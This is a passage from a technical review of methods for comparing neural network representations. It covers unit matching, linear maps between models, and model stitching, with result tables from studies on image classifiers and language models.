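Li and colleagues modelled their four image classifiers on AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers. After matching units one to one by correlation, they tested whether a few units of one network could together predict a unit of another. For each convolutional layer, they trained a sparse mapping layer that used the same weights at every position in the image. Before training, they rescaled every channel to the same variance so that channels with large activations would not dominate the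 error.

The table combines the two experiments by Li and colleagues. The second column gives the share of units whose best match in the other network correlated at 0.5 or less. The other columns give the mapping layers' average prediction error for different penalties.

| Layer | Units without a match | No penalty | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 |
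| conv2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 |
| conv3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 |
| conv4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 |
| conv5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 |

In the first two layers, a penalty of 10⁻³ set most of the weights to zero but barely raised the error. With a slightly stronger penalty, the conv1 map used an average of 4.7 of the 96 source units per prediction, at an error of 0.235. The conv2 map used an average of 2.5 of 256 units at 10⁻³. Li and colleagues concluded that these layers represent some features with a single unit each and spread others over a small group of units.

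The maps for conv3 to conv5 did badly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not fully explain this and left those layers out of later analysis. Csiszárik and colleagues attribute the difficulty to poor local minima, but the LASSO objective is convex, so it has no poor local minima. Slow training is a likelier cause, since gradient descent makes little progress along directions in which the source varies little. The table supports this explanation, because in every layer the map with no penalty had a higher error than the one with a penalty of 10⁻⁴, although it could have used the same weights. Overfitting could produce the same pattern if the errors come from held-out images. The formula M = A⁺B avoids slow training, and Csiszárik and colleagues used it as the starting point for training their stitching layers.

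Some units had nearly perfect matches and others had none, which Li and colleagues interpret as a shared core of features plus rarer ones that only some networks learn. They also suggest that two networks may devote different numbers of units to the same subspace. If one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching pairs one of the six with an almost unrelated unit.

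A unit can also lack a match because the other network mixes the same features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider one unit that represents a single feature and another that mixes n uncorrelated features equally, including that one. Their correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. With four features, Li and colleagues would have counted the unit as unmatched, although both networks represent the feature.

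To test this, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Almost no unit in one network mixed the features that both had learned in the same way as any unit in the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations. This auxiliary model re-expresses the activations using more units, with few active at once. One-to-one agreement rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8. Between two ResNet-50s, it rose at a deep layer and fell at a middle one. Low correlations between single units are therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing, though the autoencoders add their own errors.

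### How much freedom a map needs

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared one-to-one, orthogonal and unrestricted maps between networks that differed only in their random initialisation. They scored each map by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out inputs. For convolutional networks, they used only the centre position of each channel, because mapping the whole grid would take far more computation.

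In four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, all three scores were highest in the early layers and fell with depth. Orthogonal maps did almost as well as unrestricted ones, which suggests that most of the difference between two runs is a rotation. The same was true of vision transformers and of Pythia-160M. Most of the agreement appeared during the first pass over the training data, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues therefore attribute the agreement more to the shared images and architecture than to the solution reached at the end of training.

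One-to-one matches scored lower but well above chance. To test whether the individual units mattered, Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations and matched the units again. Across the layers of ResNet-18, the range of scores fell from 0.20–0.72 to 0.15–0.58. In vision transformers, the rotation made no clear difference. This fits the symmetries described earlier, since a ReLU layer permits reordering but not rotation, while a residual stream permits both.

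Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found less agreement between units. Widening a ResNet-20 up to 32 times hardly changed the one-to-one correlation. At all but the smallest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, whereas Kapoor and colleagues found better matches after training. The studies used different networks and images, which may explain the conflict. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same two frozen early blocks, units in the later layers matched much better, so part of the mismatch in deep layers may originate in the early ones.

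A rotation is not always enough to map one model's representations onto another's. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between independently trained models and measured the average error relative to the diameter of the representation space.

| Pair of models | One-to-one | Rotation and uniform scaling | Unrestricted |
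|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |

For Pythia and ResNet-18, the unrestricted map improved only slightly on the rotation, as in Kapoor and colleagues' results. For the masked autoencoders, it removed two thirds of the error left by the rotation, so those representations differed by stretching or shearing as well as rotation.

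### Maps on unfamiliar inputs

A map can fit well and still fail on other inputs, because the fitting data constrain it only in directions in which they vary. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) use this to explain an earlier result, in which maps fitted between language models on one domain had negative R² on another. They fitted ridge maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

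Armstrong and colleagues mapped a source model's representations of 100 labelled reviews into the target model's space and trained a sentiment probe on the result. The target models' own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy. The mapped probes reached only 57.5% when the map had been fitted on maths problems, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Fitting the map on 5,400 questions from nine domains raised accuracy to 81.7%, and adding 256 unlabelled reviews raised it to 89.6%. Relevant inputs therefore mattered more than labels from the target model. The test covers only one direction, so a map could pass it and still reconstruct the rest of the layer badly.

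*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) fits a map from each layer of a language model to the next and treats the residual, the part of the next layer's activations that the map fails to predict, as what that layer adds. The map takes only a token's own vector as input, so the residual includes both nonlinear changes to that vector and information that attention brings from other tokens.

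### What reconstruction error misses

Explained variance weights each direction in the target layer by its variance, whether or not the network uses that direction. Suppose the target layer is (10u, v), where u and v have equal variance. A map that reproduces only the first unit explains about 99% of the variance. If the later layers use only v, this map loses all the information they use, while a map that reproduces only the second unit keeps all of it but explains about 1% of the variance.

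In trained networks too, some features can account for much more of the variance than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. It classified new data perfectly by both. In the layer just before the output, the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for only about 5%. A map that lost just the nonlinear feature would still explain about 95% of the variance, but the network could no longer classify by that feature using the map's output.

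Rescaling every unit to the same variance, as Li and colleagues did, only partly solves this. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, more units responded to the easy feature than to the hard one, so the easy feature would still dominate. Rescaling also gives a unit that is mostly noise as much weight as any other.

Reconstruction error can be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested 48 variants of an auxiliary model that reconstructs a language model's activations. Across these variants, the error was almost uncorrelated with how much the reconstruction improved the language model's use of tools (r = 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.36).

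Limited-rank maps worsen the problem because they must discard some directions, and the least-squares solution keeps those with the most variance. Csiszárik and colleagues compared least-squares maps of rank 4, 8 and 16 with maps of the same rank trained on the task itself. The receiving network was more accurate with the task-trained maps, so the directions that varied most were not always the ones that mattered for the task.

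## Stitching two networks together

A map between two layers can reproduce most of the variance in the target layer's activations and still lose information that later layers use. Stitching checks for this by passing the map's output through the receiving network's later layers and measuring how well the combined network performs a task.

### Building a stitched network

To compare a layer of the source network with a layer of the receiving network, a researcher proceeds as follows:

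1. Freeze both networks. Keep the source's layers up to the chosen one, and the receiving network's layers after its chosen one.
2. Join the two parts with a stitching layer, which turns the source's activations into vectors of the width that the later layers expect.
3. Train only the stitching layer.
4. Measure the error of the stitched network on test data and subtract the error of the receiving network on its own.

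Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call this difference the stitching penalty. If f stands for the source's early layers, g for the receiving network's later layers and s for a stitching layer from the permitted set 𝒮, the penalty is

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal S} \mathcal{L}(g \circ s \circ f) - \mathcal{L}(\text{receiving network})$$

The loss ℒ can be an error rate or a cross-entropy. If the receiving network misclassifies 7% of the test images and the stitched network misclassifies 10%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that the source's early layers work at least as well in the receiving network as its own. Other researchers, such as Balogh and Jelasity in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), report the stitched network's performance relative to the receiving network's.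 In this example, that would be an accuracy ratio of 90/93, or about 97%.

The stitching layer is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In a convolutional network, it is normally a 1-by-1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position. For 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, this takes 4,160 weights and biases, while an affine map between all 65,536 activations would need over four billion. In a transformer, the layer applies the same affine map to every token.

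### Three training targets

Researchers train the stitching layer towards one of three targets. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) describes all three.

| Procedure | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, hard labels | Cross-entropy between the stitched network's output and the true labels |
| Task-loss matching, soft labels | Cross-entropy between the stitched network's output and the receiving network's output probabilities |
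| Direct matching | Distance between the stitching layer's output and the receiving network's own activations |

Suppose the receiving network gives a photograph of a cat a 60% probability of "cat" and 40% of "dog". Training on hard labels pushes the stitched network towards 100% "cat", while training on soft labels pushes it towards the same 60% and 40%. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both and found that the results were very highly correlated. Athanasiadis and colleagues dispute this because they found that the two methods can behave differently.

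Direct matching doesn't use the later layers until the final test. For an affine stitching layer, it is the least-squares problem from the previous section, which the pseudoinverse solves directly.

A small example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose one unit of the receiving network is always 0 or 2, and the later layers output "yes" when it exceeds 1.5. The matching unit in the source network has the same value plus or minus 0.9. The table lists the four equally common cases.

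| Receiving unit | Source unit | After direct matching | After a task-trained map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | −0.05 | −17.5 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.05 | 20.5 |

Because the source is noisy, the least-squares map shrinks its predictions towards the average. The third case then falls below 1.5, and the stitched network misclassifies it. Task-loss matching can multiply the source unit's activation by ten and shift it, which puts every case on the correct side, but this produces activations such as −17.5 that never occur in the receiving network on its own. Athanasiadis and colleagues describe task-loss matching as potentially too forgiving and direct matching as potentially too penalising.

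Two recent proposals lie between these extremes. Athanasiadis and colleagues train the stitching layer to reproduce the receiving network's activations at the join and at every later layer up to the second-to-last. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, match only the final features. Neither method needs labels, and both take into account how the later layers respond.

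### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to test whether separately trained networks capture the same visual information. Their receiving network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They replaced its first layers with those of three other networks of similar structure in turn, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture of the two. They trained each stitching layer on ImageNet with the true labels.

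The table gives the share of validation images for which the stitched network's first guess was wrong. AlexNet alone had an error of 0.43.

| Last layer taken from the source | Source trained on ImageNet | Source trained on both | Source trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| conv2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| conv3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| conv4 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
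| conv5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Joining the networks without a trained map gave an error of over 99%, as one would expect if each network arranges its channels differently. With a trained map, even the worst combination did far better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

The penalty grows with depth, and fastest for the network trained to recognise scenes. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first two layers are generic image codes, while the fifth is more specific to the task. The comparison between columns supports the claim about the fifth layer well, since all three sources went through the same procedure. The claim about the first two layers is less secure, because they didn't test the first layers of an untrained network.

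Lenc and Vedaldi also found an early sign that matching activations more closely can lead to worse task performance. In a related experiment, they turned images upside down and trained maps to undo the effect inside AlexNet. From the third convolutional layer onwards, maps trained on the classification loss led to far fewer classification errors than maps trained to reconstruct the activations, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

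### Least squares against task loss

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two approaches on three convolutional architectures: Tiny-10, a plain network of ten layers, and ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1, trained to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities' faces (the CelebA dataset). The two networks in each pair shared an architecture but started from different weights and were trained on the images in a different order. The researchers first computed the least-squares map, then used it as the starting point for 30 epochs of training with soft labels.

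Task-loss matching nearly restored the original accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20. It did worst at the join after the first convolution, where the stitched network still reached 80% of the receiving network's accuracy. Least squares did clearly worse and failed completely at several layers, but it worked fairly well in the middle of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of Tiny-10. Wider versions of ResNet-20 were easier to stitch.

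The results for faces show why relative accuracy needs a baseline. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into a CelebA network at nine layers. At one of the later layers, least squares reached 93.5% of the receiving network's accuracy and task-loss matching reached 98.4%. Always giving the more common answer for each attribute would reach 87.6% of that accuracy. Least squares therefore recovered only 47% of the receiving network's advantage over this baseline, while task-loss matching recovered 87%.

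The starting point matters because task-loss matching, unlike training a linear probe, is not a convex problem. The stitching layer's output passes through several nonlinear layers before it reaches the loss, so training can stop at a poor local minimum. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers between two Tiny-10 networks from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Most reached similar accuracy. The least-squares starts did consistently well, but some of the random starts got stuck. The measured penalty is an upper limit, because training may have missed a better stitching layer.

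This problem is worse in large modern networks. Mai and colleagues stitched together two 24-layer vision transformers: DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text. Their stitching layer consisted of two layers with a ReLU between them. The table shows accuracy on a set of satellite images after training with the task loss from three starting points, with DINOv2 as the source.

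| Start | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.1% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Direct matching | 33.1% | 57.8% | 59.3% | 67.3% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Matching the final features | 51.7% | 59.8% | 61.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

At layer 2, initializing the stitching layer non-randomly doubles the accuracy. A researcher who tried only random initialization would have concluded that the early layers of these networks are incompatible. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure of random initialization to the many frozen layers the gradient has to pass through before it reaches the stitching layer.

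Direct matching is a poor starting point at layer 2 for a related reason. It left the two sets of activations very close at the join but much further apart at the end of the network, because the frozen layers can amplify small differences. This amplification also limits what geometric similarity can guarantee. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves an upper bound on the loss that stitching adds, based on kernel alignment, the measure from which CKA derives. The bound requires the later layers to be Lipschitz, which limits how much they can magnify a change in their input.

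### When CKA and stitched accuracy disagree

Csiszárik and colleagues tested whether similarity scores track the performance of stitched networks. While they trained a stitching layer at the third layer of Tiny-10, they repeatedly measured the CKA between its output and the receiving network's own activations. The stitched network's loss improved during training, but CKA fell. Explained variance also fell, but this was inevitable because training started from the map that maximises it.

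In another experiment, they stitched a trained ResNet to itself. The stitching layer started as the identity, so the stitched network initially matched the original exactly. They then trained the layer to lower CKA while maintaining accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed, whereas stitched pairs of separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. A low CKA score therefore doesn't prove that two representations are incompatible. However, this low score came from deliberate optimisation, so it doesn't show how often such cases arise in ordinary training.

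The opposite disagreement is easier to produce. Rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA at 1, but the later layers receive inputs they can't use, as in the small network from the first section. Csiszárik and colleagues advise against fitting a stitching layer by maximising CKA because many rotated versions of the best solution would score equally well, and most of them would not work.

### Networks trained in different ways

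Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks all learn similar representations. They trained the stitching layers with hard labels and started with pairs of networks that differed only in random seed. The architectures included three widths of ResNet-18, a 164-layer ResNet, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, tested on CIFAR-10. Every pair could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. The same was true of networks trained on separate halves of the data.

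Bansal and colleagues then compared supervised networks with self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) and added a linear classifier to the end of each. Stitching these networks into a supervised ResNet-50 gave penalties of up to 5 points. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the penalty between a SimCLR network and a supervised one never exceeded 3 points, while CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across the layers. They interpret this to mean that the networks differ only in directions that don't matter for classification.

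The first half of a network trained on poor labels could also replace the same layers of a normally trained network with little loss of accuracy, except when all the labels were random. Some of these networks learned only to tell animals from objects, and others trained with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced at random.

Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000. The receiving network's accuracy improved, so the penalty was negative. Early layers from wider networks, or from later in training, also helped, but layers from narrow networks did not improve wide networks.

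The size of the effect depended on depth. With a source trained on only 5,000 images, the first few layers were almost as good as any, but the middle layers were much worse. This suggested that only some layers need a lot of data. To test this, they trained a network on 5,000 images, froze about half its layers, those at the beginning and end, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network came within about 3 points of one trained entirely on the full dataset.

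Stitching in better layers doesn't always improve a language model. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched pairs of models of different sizes from the same family. They used direct matching because training on the next-token loss would have meant passing gradients through the second half of each model. The table gives the average cross-entropy on web text, in nats per token.

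| Source | Receiving model | Source alone | Receiving model alone | Stitched | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 |
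| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

All six stitched models did worse than either of the models they came from. A penalty of 0.92 nats multiplies the perplexity by 2.5, though Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the originals. The difference from the image classifiers may come from the training target. Direct matching trains the map to reproduce the receiving model's activations, so even a perfect map would only bring the penalty to zero, whereas task-loss matching can use whatever the better source model provides.

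### Why the stitching layer must be weak

The penalty is supposed to measure the source's representation, but a powerful stitching layer could learn to compute the correct class itself and then produce whatever activations make the receiving network output it. The stitched network would then succeed with any source that still contained the necessary information, however it was encoded.

Almudévar and Ortega relate the stitching penalty to usable information. The predictors they permit are the receiving network's later layers, either alone or preceded by any permitted stitching layer. With these predictors, the cross-entropy penalty, counted as zero if negative, equals the usable information about the label that the receiving network's layer adds to that of the source network's layer. Permitting more kinds of stitching layer can lower the best achievable penalty but never raise it, so whether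 two layers can be stitched depends on which kinds are permitted.

A single affine map is a natural limit for a stitching layer because a network's next layer usually begins with a linear step, which can absorb the map. The stitched network then has the same architecture as the originals. Bansal and colleagues also tried larger convolutions, covering up to 9 by 9 positions, between networks with different seeds. The penalties stayed low, and the size of the convolution made little difference.

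Their main control was to stitch an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was low at early layers but high at later ones, so the stitching layer couldn't make up for missing training there. CKA followed the same pattern, which suggests that early layers resemble random ones in some respects. A low penalty at an early layer, including Lenc and Vedaldi's first layer, is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing there. The useful measure is how far the penalty falls below the penalty for an untrained network.

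Retraining all the later layers, rather than training only a small stitching layer, would make the comparison nearly useless. When Bansal and colleagues retrained the later layers of a 164-layer ResNet, the comparison could fail to distinguish trained early layers from random ones.

Mai and colleagues used a different control because their networks had never trained on the satellite images, so the stitching layer could improve accuracy just by adapting to the new task. To measure this effect, they inserted the same trainable layer into each network on its own, which they call self-stitching. A linear probe on the unaltered DINOv2 scored 46.7%, while DINOv2 stitched to itself at layer 22 scored 69.9%. The two combinations of different networks scored 71.8% and 72.2% at that layer. Most of the improvement over the probe therefore came from the added layer, and only about 2 points came from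 combining two networks.

Self-stitching can perform poorly at early layers. At layer 6, the self-stitched DINOv2 scored 41.5%, less than the probe on the unaltered network. A stitching layer that left the activations almost unchanged would have done better, so training probably ended in a poor solution. This may partly explain why the combinations of two different networks, which scored 53.8% and 59.8%, had a larger advantage over self-stitching at that layer.

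### The case for stitching over probes and CKA

Bansal and colleagues prefer stitching to linear probes for early layers, where the classes are not yet linearly separable. The receiving network's later layers act as a powerful nonlinear probe, but they are frozen, so they can't adapt to the source. A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether another network could use the representation.

Stitching and linear probing can become equivalent at the end of a network. If only a final linear classifier with weights W and biases c follows the stitching layer, the stitched network turns the source's activations a into the scores (aM + b)W + c. This is a linear function of a plus a constant. If no column of W is a linear combination of the others, M and b can be chosen to produce any such function. Training the stitching layer with hard labels then amounts to training a linear probe on the source.

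Their objections to CKA are different:

- CKA counts features that the task doesn't need. Suppose a layer has 64 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and a copy of it has 1,000 additional units of random noise with the same variance. The CKA between the two is only about 0.25. A stitching layer can ignore the noise and lose nothing.
- CKA is symmetric, so it can show that two layers differ but not which is better.
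- CKA has no natural unit. It is hard to say what separates a score of 0.9 from one of 0.8, whereas a stitching penalty is in the same units as the task's error.
- CKA ignores some changes that matter. Shuffling all the positions in an image grid, in the same way for every image, leaves the score unchanged but destroys the spatial structure. A 1-by-1 convolution can't undo the shuffle, so stitching detects it.

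Bansal and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the first advantage. Stitching can ignore irrelevant features only because it depends on a particular task, so it would also ignore a feature that another task needs. It also requires training, and stitching different architectures together requires a careful choice of stitching layer. The last objection to CKA applies only when the researcher chooses to treat every position of every channel as a separate unit in the activation matrix.

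### Reading a penalty of 3 percentage points

A penalty of 3 points on CIFAR-10 means that accuracy on similar images will fall by about 3 points if someone replaces the receiving network's early layers with the source network's and trains a suitable stitching layer. A better stitching layer might make the drop smaller.

If stitching lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, the stitched network could get 3% of the images newly wrong, or it could get 10% newly wrong and 7% newly right. The drop therefore doesn't show how many images the stitched and receiving networks agree on. To measure that, Athanasiadis and colleagues compare the two networks' predictions on each image rather than their overall accuracy. The significance of a drop also depends on the original error rate. A rise in error from 5% to 8% is an increase of more than half, while a rise from 40% to 43% is an increase of less than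 a tenth.

The accuracy lost by stitching also depends on how detailed the task is. Almudévar and Ortega tested the same frozen layers on a dataset with 100 image classes, then again with those classes grouped into 20 broader ones. With few exceptions, the stitched networks came at least as close to the receiving network's accuracy on the 20 broader classes as on the original 100. Two layers can therefore be interchangeable for a broad task, such as telling flowers from fish, but not for a more detailed one, such as telling roses from tulips.

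A low penalty also doesn't prove that the two layers contain the same information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) successfully stitched networks that represented very different things. Each penalty also applies to stitching in only one direction. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, Almudévar and Ortega found that the two directions often gave similar results, but in many pairs one direction worked much better than the other. They propose dividing the stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's in each direction and reporting the lower of the two ratios.

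## When dissimilar networks can be stitched

Most stitching experiments join layers at matching depths, where the layers are expected to be similar. A good measure should also give low scores to layers that differ. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether stitching does this, using 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers, all trained on CIFAR-10. With task-loss matching, they stitched every block of each network into every block of every network, including itself, for 256 ordered pairs of networks. If two blocks had image grids of different sizes, the stitching layer also resized the grid.

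The stitched networks reached accuracies near 90% whenever the source layer was at least as deep as the receiving layer, measured as a fraction of each network's length. Even a layer near the end of one network could replace one near the beginning of another. The researchers had expected each layer to replace only a few layers at a similar depth. Putting an early layer's activations into a late position worked much less well. Untrained networks gave low accuracy at almost every join, so the stitching layer wasn't learning the whole task by itself.

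Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Networks may discard details layer by layer until little but the class remains, in which case the stitching layer only has to pass on the class. Alternatively, under what they call the hacking hypothesis, the stitching layer may produce unrealistic activations that still lead to the right answer. To test this hypothesis, they trained a second set of stitching layers by direct matching. The outputs of the task-trained layers were usually further from the receiving network's own activations than those of the directly matched layers, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

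### Is a layer most similar to itself?

Balogh and Jelasity turned these doubts into two tests in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, the most similar layer should be the one at the same position. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 and compared all the blocks. For task-loss matching, they started from the direct-matching solution and trained for 30 epochs.

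The table shows the share of layers that each measure matched to the right partner. PWCCA is a weighted average of the correlations that CCA finds, and the Procrustes distance is the error left by the best orthogonal map. Direct matching appears twice because it has two possible scores, the error of the map and the accuracy of the stitched network.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
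|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

The four geometric scores pass the first test by construction, because any layer predicts itself without error and correlates perfectly with itself. Stitched accuracy can fail, because a stitched network can be more accurate than the receiving network. The result depends only on which layer scores highest, so task-loss matching can fail by a fraction of a percentage point. But the scores from task-loss matching also failed to separate the layers clearly. In ResNet-18, very distant layers could score as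 high as the layer itself.

The second test is harder, and task-loss matching did worse on it than CKA and both versions of direct matching. No measure did well on the transformers. This may be partly because neighbouring transformer blocks only add small updates to the same residual stream, which would make their representations hard to tell apart.

### Activations outside the normal range

Balogh and Jelasity then tested the hacking hypothesis with a detector for unusual activations. Comparing distances had proved inconclusive, so they trained a separate detector for each layer of each receiving network:

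1. Record the layer's normal activations and train a new classifier to predict the image's class from them.
2. Train the classifier further, so that a quantity called the energy is low for these activations and high for activations produced by unrelated images.
3. Pass ordinary CIFAR-10 images through the source network and the stitching layer, and compare the energies of the resulting activations with those of normal ones.

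If the classifier gives the ten classes scores z₁ to z₁₀, the energy is

$$E = -\ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

A score of 20 for one class and 0 for the rest gives an energy of about −20, while ten scores of 0 give −2.3. Low energy therefore means that at least one class has a high score. The AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation, measures how well the energies distinguish the stitching layer's output from normal activations.

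With task-loss matching, the separation was complete for most pairs of layers, even though the stitched networks were highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. Some layers stitched to themselves also ended up with abnormal activations, even though their stitching layers had started as the identity map, which reproduces the normal activations exactly. Training on the task had therefore moved these stitching layers away from a perfect match.

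Balogh and Jelasity also ruled out a simpler cause, the resizing of the image grid. Stitching distant layers of a ResNet usually involves this resizing, which might itself produce odd activations. They built a ResNet whose grid stays the same size throughout and found the same pattern.

An AUROC near 1 shows that a detector can tell two sets of activations apart, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are. The result is more convincing because direct matching gave high accuracy only when the same detectors could not distinguish its output from normal activations, and low accuracy otherwise.

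### Where direct matching fails

Direct matching does better because an affine map can't reconstruct an early layer's activations from a late layer that has lost most of the image's detail. Task-loss matching doesn't penalise this failure if the final answer is right.

Its results on transformers were still poor. Using stitched accuracy to identify the corresponding block worked only 11.85% of the time, against 8.33% for guessing. On ImageNet, stitching a late layer to another layer of the same network gave very low accuracy, especially in transformers. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that these small networks may either have brittle representations because the task is too hard for them, or have late layers that vary in too few directions for a good match.

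The two ways of scoring direct matching can also disagree. In a further test, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether layers with similar scores had similarly accurate linear probes. For stitched accuracy, the rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.98 across two architectures and three datasets. For the map's reconstruction error, it was not significant for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and was only 0.41 for the transformer on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This fits the earlier point that reconstruction error ignores which directions the later layers use.

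### Stitching colours and noise into a digit classifier

The experiments so far used networks trained to recognise the same objects. Smith and colleagues asked whether stitching can distinguish networks that rely on different cues. They gave each MNIST image a background colour determined by its digit, so a network could identify the digit by either shape or colour. They then trained ResNet-18s on altered versions of the images in which only one of these cues predicted the label.

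The early layers of every source network tested, including one trained on plain patches of colour, could replace those of a network trained to recognise digits on random backgrounds. On the images with matching digits and colours, the digit network was 97.8% accurate alone and 99.9% accurate when the colour-patch network's layers before the first residual block replaced its own.

This result alone doesn't prove much, because a network trained on colour may still pass on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They took a classifier trained on ordinary greyscale digits, with an accuracy of 99.0%, and trained and tested the stitching layer only on patches of colour. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer, because the stitching layer had learned to turn each colour into activations that the later layers classify as a particular digit.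 The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, since telling ten colours apart is easier than recognising digits.

They then replaced the source network's activations with artificial ones, drawing one random vector for each class and making thousands of noisy copies of it. These also worked in the digit classifiers. The table shows similar tests with larger networks, all ResNet-50s. Stylized ImageNet consists of ImageNet pictures with altered textures, so a network has to rely more on shape. The first number in each row is for the earliest join, and the last is for the join just before the final classifier.

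| Source | Receiving network | Accuracy at six joins, % | Receiving network alone, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise, 1,000 classes | ImageNet | 4.8, 4.1, 96.6, 100, 100, 100 | 76.1 |
| Ten-class ImageNet | Birdsong | 15.4, 19.0, 25.0, 46.2, 75.6, 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4, 58.6, 61.5, 65.3, 70.4, 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6, 11.2, 17.6, 30.3, 45.5, 49.2 | 76.1 |

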